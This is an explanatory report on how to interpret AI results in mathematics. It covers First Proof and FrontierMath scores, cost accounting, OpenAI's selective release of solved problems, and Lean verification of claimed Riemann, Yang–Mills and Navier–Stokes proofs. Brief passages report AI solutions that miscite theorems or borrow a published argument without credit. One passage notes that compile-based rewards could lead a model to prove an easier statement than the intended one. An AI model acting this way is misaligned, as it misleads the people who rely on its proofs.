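| Third | ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 9 | 55–99.7% |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra | No harness | 7 | 35–93% |
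| Third | MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 12–74% |
| Third | Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Third | Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | 0–31% |

OpenAI's model alone went from five passes to seven while its cost fell from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil's cost fell to $1,888, so its two extra passes over plain Astra cost about $926 each. First Proof says ProofCouncil has gained two problems since June, but the verdicts show a gain of three. The organisers may have credited it with the problem it lost to server errors. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean also used Astra but passed three fewer problems than Astra alone, and Humanize passed none after spending about $2,000.

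Siege submitted only five solutions, and three passed. That caution makes sense under the new marking. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no submission 0, a system with probability p of being right gains p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average by submitting. It should therefore submit only when it is more likely right than wrong. But the headline figures count only passes, so a system gets no credit for withholding a bad proof.

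### What ten problems can show

The intervals in the table are wide because ten problems is a small sample. Suppose a system has a fixed chance of passing any problem of a certain kind, and the ten problems are a random sample of that kind. For seven passes, the exact 95% interval for that chance runs from about 35% to 93%. A system with a 35% chance would pass seven or more problems only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a 93% chance would pass seven or fewer about as rarely. Astra, which passed seven of the ten, could therefore be a system that fails most problems of this kind or one that rarely fails. The apparent gains between June and October could also be partly luck.

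Adding more problems would narrow the interval only slowly. With 70 passes out of 100, it would still run from about 60% to 79%, and grading at First Proof's rate would take 300 specialists. Suitable problems are also scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate in their first paper that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year.

A pooled score can be far above any one system's rate if the systems pass different problems. If four systems each pass 30% of problems, independently of one another, the chance that all four fail a given problem is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. Together they would pass about 76% of problems, two and a half times any one system's rate. The four systems in the second batch overlapped much more, so the group passed seven problems and its best system passed six. But a pooled score can rise simply because more teams enter. In October, five systems together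 passed all ten problems, although no single system did.

The problems weren't a random sample either. Before the second batch, the contributors gave their problems to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 with a 30-minute limit, and those models solved none of the final ten. A set chosen this way is harder for AI than everyday lemmas, so the scores probably understate how often a system would help with those. The rules also excluded some systems, including Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). Combining the batches wouldn't solve the sample-size problem, because the questions and the marking both changed between June and October, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against it.

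Referees also add some noise. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes an attempt to turn the second batch into a benchmark for proof-checking software. The researchers dropped one error-ridden system and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed, which left 16 of the original 39. Some of the disagreements were minor. On one proof, for instance, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and another "minor revisions", both of which are passing grades.

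### From a high score to professional ability

Saturation shows that a test has become too easy for the best systems. It can't show whether they barely clear it or could handle something much harder. To get from a saturated test to the conclusion that a system is as good as a professional mathematician, someone has to accept all of these premises:

1. The system worked out the answers and didn't find them ready-made.
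2. Its marks reflect sound reasoning.
3. The problems resemble the ones professionals try to solve.
4. Professionals would do no better on the same test.
5. Solving such problems is most of what professionals do.

A system may not have worked out the answers itself if the test is contaminated, meaning that its problems, answers or key ideas were in the training data or somewhere the system could look them up. Contamination is a concern for FrontierMath because OpenAI commissioned and owns its original 300 questions. Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that the company had access to the solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI planned to withhold. Access doesn't prove that anyone trained a model on them, and the disclosure predates Tier 4. Even without a leak, developers can give their models an advantage by training them on the same style of question. Short, checkable answers make this convenient,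 because a program can reward the model for each correct one.

First Proof is fairly good evidence against the suspicion of memorisation. Astra passed seven problems whose solutions had never been public, so it couldn't have memorised them. Each batch can provide this assurance only once, because the organisers publish everything afterwards. Later results are also likely to get weaker marking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* tested its own harness on the third batch, but it used a second language model to compare the results with the published answers, and nobody refereed the proofs.

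A problem's main idea may already be published even when its solution is secret. Schwartz's problem in the second batch was a variant of a conjecture about paper Möbius bands that he had already proved in a published paper. He wrote beforehand that a good graduate student who knew that proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published argument. Some of the solutions copied his terminology and his labels for points, and two never cited the paper. This contaminates the problem as a test of originality, though recognising that Schwartz's paper was relevant and translating its argument into a different setting took some skill. Mathematicians adapt published arguments all the time, but they must cite them, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that the borrowing would have got a human submission flagged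 for plagiarism.

A right answer can also come from wrong reasoning, which FrontierMath's script can't detect. Making answers hard to guess guards against lucky guesses, but a model can still extrapolate from small cases. Suppose a problem asks for the number of arrangements of 1,000 objects. A model could compute the count for 1 to 12 objects, find a formula that fits, and apply it to 1,000 without knowing why it holds. Reviewers try to exclude such problems, but they can't foresee every pattern. Mathematicians also find many of their conjectures by extrapolating from small cases.

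First Proof's referees caught several failures that a final-answer check would have missed. Problem 5 asked the systems to prove or disprove that an equation has at most one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly chose "prove", so a script would have given it full marks. But its argument misquoted a theorem at the decisive step, and all three referees rejected it. On Guth's problem, the same model cited a theorem that doesn't appear in the earlier paper of his it named. That theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove. The referees also repeatedly found the uneven detail that Tao describes, and sometimes a solution asserted the hardest step without proving it. Writing and citation were still weak in October, when only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

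How closely test problems resemble research problems depends partly on what the solver knows in advance. Researchers often don't know whether a conjecture is true, or whether any proof is within reach. Solvers of a First Proof problem know that somebody has found a short proof. The prompt OpenAI supplied for ChatGPT also included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved", and problems that begin with "Prove that" reveal that the statement is true. The organisers reduced this advantage by phrasing some problems as open questions, and Momus twice set out to prove the wrong answer. Only unsolved problems would remove the advantage entirely, but the organisers need a solution of their own to be confident that a problem is fair.

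Humans were guaranteed to score ten out of ten on First Proof because the organisers accepted only problems that their contributors had solved, so the score is weak evidence for the headline on Castelvecchi's article, which says that humans outperformed AI. Giving Guth the other nine problems and 24 hours would mostly measure how specialised mathematicians are. Specialists given a few weeks for a problem in their own field might do very well, but First Proof didn't test any, so it can't show how a typical professional would score under the same conditions.

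The contributors' estimates show that the problems that take people longest aren't always the hardest for AI. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy, who contributed Problem 6, had spent four or five months on it and the larger conjecture it came from. ChatGPT solved it for $11. Guth had spent about two weeks on his problem, at a third of his working time, and none of the four systems could solve it. Williams suggested to Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, and were not necessarily harder. If she is right, a high score mostly predicts success on problems close to existing work, and professionals whose research is further from it would get less help than the score implies.

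Problem 7 best illustrates what these tests leave out. It came from Sucharit Sarkar of UCLA and concerned a new geometric object. He wrote in advance that the novelty was in the definition, and that the rest was fairly easy once someone understood it. He and his co-authors had tried for two or three hours to prove that the object had a certain property, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. This was the only problem in the batch that all four systems solved. The systems did work that had taken Sarkar and his co-authors a few hours, but people had already invented the object and thought of the question.

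Abouzaid and colleagues say in the first paper that they test only the last and best-specified stage of research. Their example is Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about shapes and on Richard Hamilton's method for deforming them. An exam that posed Perelman's final step as a question would have given away much of what made it possible. Good scores on such a test don't make a system a professional, but they are a good reason to use it. Proving lemmas is a real part of a mathematician's job, and a system that can do it overnight for a few dollars is valuable even if it never has a question of its own. By June, the organisers still had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

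## Unsolved problems as a test

Unsolved problems have no known solution that could leak or that a model could have memorised. Unlike the problems in First Proof, they also leave the solver uncertain whether a proof exists.

Without an answer key, though, the examiner can only guess how hard a question is from how many people have failed to answer it and how seriously they tried. The question may also have already been answered in a forgotten paper. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because the number of problems attempted is usually not reported and the success rate can't be calculated.

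### Open problems with published answers

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, whose website lists the problems, objected at once. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom said that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. This was useful, since old results are often scattered and use inconsistent terminology, but it showed an ability to search the literature rather than to prove new theorems.

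Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) gives an idea of how common such cases were. The researchers ran a Gemini-based system on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. AI filtered the answers, and human experts judged those that remained. The team reported results on 13 problems (1.9%). Eight of those already had solutions in the literature. The other five (0.7%) seemed to be new, although a literature search can't prove that no earlier solution exists. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

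Even with an agreed list of problems, the success rate depends on what is counted. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which a proof-searching AI agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, or 2.5%. But the nine statements came from only seven problems, since some problems had several parts or variants, and the agent had unambiguously resolved only four of the seven. One of the others depended on what Erdős meant by "density".

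### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a collection of research questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. It started with 14 problems and has grown to 50. The contributors rate the value of a solution to each problem before any AI system solves it, which makes it harder to exaggerate or belittle the achievement afterwards. The scale has four levels: moderately interesting, solid result, major advance and breakthrough.

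The contributors also estimate how many mathematicians have seriously attempted each problem. In the first set, the estimates ranged from 2–4 people to 50–100. They also guess how long the best-qualified mathematician, working full time, would need to have an even chance of success. Those guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, though Epoch AI notes that the mathematicians warned they might be no better than noise.

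A computer program checks each answer, so every problem must have a solution that is hard to find but easy to verify. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular pattern of symmetries, known as M₂₃. Software can quickly test any candidate, but no known technique, including very large computer searches, can find one that works. Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number. For these, the AI submits an algorithm, and the program tests it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for a search. Passing is strong evidence, but not proof, that the algorithm works in general.

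This format excludes most of mathematics, because most open problems require a proof of a general statement. A proof that the requested object doesn't exist also earns no credit. Epoch AI aimed for problems with at least an 80% chance of being solvable as stated, but it estimates that 10–40% of the collection is unsolvable. To limit that risk, it leaves out requests for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe. That rule would probably have excluded the Jacobian conjecture, which Claude disproved in July with a short formula. Also in July, Epoch AI removed two problems because their checking programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

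The first solution came in March 2026, for a problem about hypergraphs, networks whose links can join more than two points. AI Beat's *When an AI Writes the Math Paper* (2026) credits GPT-5.4 Pro, which Kevin Barreto and Liam Price guided with a prompting method they had developed on Erdős problems. Epoch AI had said in advance that it would treat such collaborations with caution and look at who supplied the main idea. It had similarly warned about solutions that depend on an overlooked paper or a month of supercomputer time.

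Epoch AI removes a problem from the collection once someone solves it, because later systems could look up the answer. The collection can therefore show that AI has solved a problem of a certain importance, but it can't produce a score for comparing two models. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says that the collection provides "something of a 'denominator'". That description is fair, with the caveat that outsiders can try each problem as often as they like without reporting it.

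### FrontierMath Erdős

Models can be scored properly only if they all attempt the same problems on the same terms. Epoch AI set up such a test with Bloom and released it on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom's site had 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. Bloom had previously criticised using the whole list as a benchmark, since many of the problems AI had solved needed only small changes to well-known techniques. For this test he picked the problems that seemed most interesting and difficult, and required that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a human had produced it.

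The result was 68 conjectures covering slightly fewer separate problems. Three concern the number of colours needed to paint every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and the test has one conjecture for each. Another seven are about Sidon sets (sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different), so one new idea could conceivably solve several of them.

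The AI has to write a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so the test can include conjectures that turn out to be false. It gets one attempt at each conjecture, without human guidance or internet access, and has to stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that was not yet in Lean's library. A system could therefore find a correct argument and run out of money before it finished writing the code, so the scores probably understate how much mathematics the models can do.

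Epoch AI tested five models: a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and the others solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

One of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. He later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. If you keep doubling in this way, the largest of n numbers is half of 2ⁿ. Other sets have a somewhat smaller largest number, but Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

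#### What a solution cost

The cost of a solution depends heavily on which attempts are included. The figures below are calculated from those Adamczewski and Bloom report.

| Attempts included | Conjectures solved | Success rate | Total cost | Cost per solved conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official run, if every attempt had stopped at $300 | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | About $20,300 | About $10,100 |
| Official run, as it happened | 3 of 68 | 4.4% | $36,000–38,000 | $12,000–13,000 |
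| All attempts | 5 of 68 | 7.4% | Over $220,000 | Over $44,000 |
| Only the cheapest success on each solved conjecture | 5 of 5 | 100% | $1,586 | $317 |

The top two rows differ because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch AI ran the test. Epoch AI measured spending using an older model's prices, but Astra turned out to cost about twice as much. The failed attempts, which should have stopped at $300, cost $545–572 each. An attempt that disproved the 1931 conjecture cost $405, and Epoch AI left it out of the official score because it was over budget.

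The bottom row shows what outsiders would have seen if Epoch AI had announced only its best results. Its numbers are accurate, but they make a solution look about 140 times cheaper than it does in the row that includes all the attempts.

The repeated attempts also show that neither 3% nor 7% is Astra's chance of solving a typical conjecture on the list. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but it never succeeded in 172 completed attempts on 56 others. Its chance was apparently close to 100% for a couple of the conjectures and low for most of the rest. Astra might still solve some of the 56 with more attempts, because it made only about three on each, and two of the five conjectures it did solve took three attempts to produce one success.

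The evidence that Astra is better than the other models comes more from the repeated attempts than from the official scores. A model with a 3% chance of solving each of the 68 conjectures would still get an official score of zero about one time in eight. In the repeated attempts, Astra solved the same two conjectures every time, and none of the other four models solved either.

By late October the official score was already a poor guide to what AI could do. According to Epoch AI's results page *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures as of 29 October. Bloom had estimated that before August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The total of 17 combines everyone's solutions, and nobody knows how many attempts they made, so it can't be used to calculate a success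 rate for any system.

### OpenAI's October release

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a model the company had started training on 28 August had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The announcement didn't identify the problems. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, sorted into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an internal evaluation in which the company had given the model about 4,000 problems.

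OpenAI corrected some of the manuscripts almost immediately. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three on 7 October, after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and OpenAI warned that some of the rest could contain errors.

Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a solve rate of 9.3%, but the true rate could be higher or lower. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved problems that the staff found too minor to publish. If the staff left out as many correct solutions as they published, the rate would be 18.6%. Some of the unchecked proofs may also be wrong, which would lower the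 rate. Counting only the 42% with Lean versions would leave about 156 families, or 3.9% of the problems.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that one family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. A family might answer several of the 4,000 problems or make partial progress on one. Dividing the number of families by the number of problems would therefore give an unreliable success rate, even if every proof were correct.

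Results on the 4,000 problems are just as hard to interpret. A 9% success rate would be far more impressive on Bloom's 68 conjectures than on 4,000 questions that had attracted little attention. Some of the 4,000 may also have already been answered in the literature, as Weil's ten were.

It is also unclear how many times the model tried each problem. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI hasn't published the prompts. Even if a paper came from one prompt, the company could have run that prompt ten times and kept the best answer.

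OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result excludes failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 problems had taken three hours, the evaluation would have used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per published family. The true total could easily be higher, because failed attempts tend to run until someone stops them. In Epoch AI's official run, Astra's failures cost more than twice as much as its two successes.

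OpenAI had revealed even less when it released ten results in August. The company described them as a selection, and Willison (2026) pointed out that it gave a cost for the solutions without disclosing how many problems it had paid to attempt but not solved. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's remark that two publicly available models had since solved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. Part of Astra's apparent lead may therefore have come from OpenAI's decision to try those problems. Other models tested on the ten will probably have a higher success rate than on a fresh set, because these problems are already known to be within AI's reach.

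### What a report needs to contain

Outsiders can calculate a success rate and a cost per solution only if the report includes:

- every problem on the list, how someone chose it, and proof that the list was final before the first attempt
- the number of attempts at each problem and the rule for stopping
- the model, harness, prompts and any human help
- the result of every attempt, including crashes, and who decided what counted as solved
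- the cost of every attempt, successful or not
- the search for earlier solutions, including who carried it out

FrontierMath Erdős comes close to this standard. Epoch AI published the problems, code and rules, but its additional attempts were less systematic than the official run.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) asked AI companies for much of the same information. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, and AGMAI says they accept no payment for the work. OpenAI had approached some of them about creating an advisory board, but they decided to set up an independent group instead. They asked mathematicians how companies should release AI results and received more than 600 replies.

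AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's release. If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to publish it and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody understands it yet, the company should:

- search the literature and cite the sources of related ideas
- produce a readable paper and, as far as possible, a formal proof
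- deposit the work in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- name the model and publish the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- explain how it chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve
- help to pay for the work of understanding the results

The request about failures matters most for calculating a success rate, but it lets the company decide which problems were "comparable". A full list would let others make that judgement.

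OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the total number of problems, average computing costs, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families and a record of corrections. It withheld the model's name, the prompts and the computing time for individual problems. It also used its own GitHub repository, although it said it was looking for an alternative hosted by the mathematical community. AGMAI stressed that its involvement wasn't an endorsement of the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

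In *A Modest Proposal* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that anyone who uses AI agents to prove a theorem should describe the method in detail, as experimental scientists do. One reader objected that a proof anyone can check is already more reproducible than most research, and that nobody asks human mathematicians to make their inspiration repeatable. Woit replied that he cared less about reproducibility than about letting mathematicians understand and use the new methods.

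The objection holds when the only question is whether a theorem is true, because earlier failures don't make a proof less valid. But a claim that a system can solve open problems is about how often it succeeds, which the proof doesn't show. AGMAI would prefer companies to stop trying advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If the models were available, outsiders could run them on problems they choose and count the failures.

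## What a computer-checked proof establishes

Checking that a proof is correct is easier than measuring how often a system succeeds, at least when the proof is written in Lean. Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one, and in 2026 this was often the harder job.

### How Lean checks a proof

Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A Lean proof looks like a computer program, and its writer can use shortcuts, such as a command that simplifies an expression. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands the shortcuts into a much more detailed proof in a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel then goes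 through that proof one step at a time.

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is a simple example. Lean builds the whole numbers from zero and an operation that gives the next number, so 2 is the number after the number after zero. Addition has two rules. Adding zero to a gives a, and adding the number after b to a gives the number after a + b. The kernel applies the second rule twice and the first rule once, which shows that both sides of the equation are the same number. A proof of a famous conjecture has far more steps, but the kernel checks each one in the same mechanical way.

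Only the kernel has to be right. If the elaborator has a bug, or an AI model writes nonsense, the kernel should reject the result. Lean's kernel has had bugs, so programmers have written others in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Slides from Lean (2026) describe a public website where anyone can submit a kernel and where disagreements between kernels reveal bugs.

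Every proof also rests on assumptions, called axioms. Lean has three standard ones:

- Statements that imply each other are interchangeable.
- It is possible to pick an element from any non-empty collection.
- Objects that mathematicians group together as equivalent, such as 1/2 and 2/4, can be treated as equal.

Lean's three standard axioms fit with what mathematicians ordinarily assume, but users can add their own axioms, including false ones, or skip a step with a placeholder called "sorry". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore tells people to run a command that lists every axiom a proof uses. If the list contains anything beyond the standard three, the proof is incomplete.

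### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof can pass all these checks and still mislead. Suppose someone defines a prime as a number that has no divisor strictly between 1 and itself, then claims that three consecutive whole numbers can all be prime. In Lean, the definition and the claim look like this:

```
def IsPrime (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ d ∣ n

theorem three_in_a_row :
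  ∃ n, IsPrime n ∧ IsPrime (n + 1) ∧ IsPrime (n + 2)
```

The claim is false because three consecutive whole numbers can't all be prime. At least one of them is even, and the only even prime is 2, so the only candidates are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4). Each contains 1 or 4, neither of which is prime.

But this definition doesn't exclude 1. No whole number lies strictly between 1 and 1, so 1 counts as "prime", and 1, 2, 3 becomes a valid example. Lean will accept the proof, and the list of axioms will show nothing unusual. The only fault is that the definition doesn't match the usual meaning of "prime", which Lean doesn't check. If the author adds the condition that n is greater than 1, the proof fails.

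The Lean community warns that the same thing can happen with famous problems. Someone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, or redefine the whole numbers so that a theorem only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In a library of millions of lines, the faulty definition could be anywhere. AI may make this more common, because training that rewards a model whenever its code compiles could also reward it for proving something easier than the intended theorem.

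### Four criteria for the Riemann proof

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London runs the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean. On 12 November 2026, he published four criteria on its blog for judging any claim that Lean has verified a proof. Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis eight days later, so its checkers could use criteria that were already public. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they applied each criterion.

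The formal statement has to be correct. Alpöge used the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, instead of writing his own. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the project behind it more than a year earlier. The statement concerns the Riemann zeta function, which equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Mathlib's version fits on one line but still needs care. For example, the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement.

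The code also has to compile, meaning Lean can process all of it without errors. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that the library has 175,187 files. Dozens of people compiled the library, and all obtained the same export file, a record of the raw proof. Xataka reports that an isolated rebuild at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) matched that file byte for byte.

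The code also has to prove the intended statement, not just a similar one. Nobody could read 17 million lines to rule out an altered definition, so the communities put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared that file with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. The comparison should have exposed any change to the meaning of the zeta function in his library, like the change in the example about primes.

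Buzzard's remaining criterion is that the proof is valid and doesn't exploit a flaw in Lean. The checkers worked on the export file because the original code could in principle have contained malicious instructions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own runs. According to HeadTopics, a checker called nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three. A third, lean4lean, passed all 175,187 files, though five passed only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps. The proof used only the three standard axioms.

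Kernels written in different languages still implement the same logic, so if that logic had a flaw, every kernel might accept the same false proof. However, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, as long as set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

The checks made experts only slightly more confident. Before they were complete, James Maynard of the University of Oxford was "98 or 99 percent certain", according to a press report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. He added that people had to be careful that Lean was verifying the right thing. Afterwards, Sutherland put the chance of anything odd at about zero. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed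 bugs.

The checks also covered a generalised Riemann hypothesis, which unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) identifies as the version for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and help mathematicians study particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. The result holds for every Dirichlet L-function but doesn't cover broader families. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge as expecting the method to prove the extended Riemann hypothesis too, given more time. Mathematicians don't always use "generalised" and "extended" in the same way, so anyone who claims to have proved either should name the functions.

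### Yang–Mills: a theorem that was too weak

For the Riemann hypothesis, the checkers had a trusted statement before they had a proof. For Yang–Mills existence, OpenAI supplied both the formal theorem and its proof, so it chose the statement that its own proof would be checked against. This is especially risky for existence theorems, which claim that some object meets a list of conditions. If the list is incomplete, a much simpler object may qualify. For example, finding an odd number above a million doesn't prove that there is a prime above a million.

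A committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined OpenAI's proof. Douglas and colleagues wrote in early November that the committee had set out to check the definitions, the problem statement, and whether the code agreed with the informal proof. In a statement on 25 November, they reported that OpenAI's formal theorem was initially "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed.

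The statement doesn't describe the missing conditions. Since the submission passed, OpenAI's construction evidently had the properties that the committee wanted, although the original theorem didn't require them. But Lean would have accepted that weaker theorem even if the construction had lacked those properties, so the Lean check alone wasn't enough evidence that the construction had them.

The committee withheld OpenAI's material while it worked, so outsiders couldn't look for mistakes in the 1,147-page written proof. This caused a good deal of controversy. The committee still thinks a short, fixed delay is useful, because a release can then come with an account of what the proof establishes. It also thinks physicists should decide on such a policy together. In the meantime, it has released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed and with a list of known problems.

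### Navier–Stokes: code that doesn't match the paper

OpenAI released a written paper and a Lean proof for its Navier–Stokes result. The paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth force, has a speed that grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI identifies this as statement C of the official problem and says its proof also establishes statement D. GPT-6 Astra produced the Lean proof in 17 hours.

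A Lean proof can compile even when the written proof it was based on is wrong, so it does not always serve as a check on the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows this, starting with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave Astra a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead. When x is 0, the original expression is 1 and the false version is −1. Asked to turn the false argument into Lean, Astra returned a correct proof with the correct factors, which compiled even though the error remained in the written proof.

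The researchers found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work too. Lemma 8.6 in the paper limits the size of the solution to a certain equation and of the solution's derivatives. To control the first m derivatives, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the function on the other side of the equation. The Lean version uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker result because it assumes more. That function has derivatives of every order, so the extra assumption probably doesn't undermine the main theorem. In a part about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

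Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, who led the team, thinks the code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI responded that its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. If they did, Lean hasn't checked the one in the paper. Anyone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger version of Lemma 8.6 can't rely on the code for it either, so the paper needs ordinary refereeing even if the code proves the theorem.

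This kind of mismatch can be quick to find. When the researchers asked Astra to compare Lemma 8.6 with the Lean code, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes. They also argue that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, because ordinary mathematical writing can be ambiguous. The halting problem is the task of predicting whether any given computer program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in every case. But their argument applies to a method that would have to work on every possible text. Experts can still compare one paper with one piece of code, as the researchers did.

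### Does a proof that nobody understands count?

Alpöge avoided a mismatch by releasing no paper. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he didn't want to attach a "slop writeup" to the problem, and that he admitted the code was full of garbage but pointed out that it compiled. He said a widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a readable version was a joke. He has also acknowledged that the proof uses techniques outside his specialism that he doesn't fully understand. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called releasing the proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous".

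Mathematicians had a similar argument in 1976 over Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The computer checked nearly 2,000 cases, and nobody could realistically repeat that work by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of proof, because part of the evidence was a kind of computer experiment. Other mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, but it still needed a computer. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes that a formal check followed in 2005. Mathematicians now treat the theorem as proved, even though nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand.

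The Riemann proof was checked far more reliably than the four colour proof, which relied on a program written for one problem in the 1970s, but its argument is much less clear. Appel and Haken understood why their cases were sufficient, so the doubt was mostly about the computer's work. Alpöge can describe the strategy of the Riemann proof, which adapts an existing method for a simpler setting, but not every part of the execution. The four colour theorem therefore supports accepting the Riemann hypothesis as true, but it is a weaker precedent for accepting a proof that its author can't fully explain.

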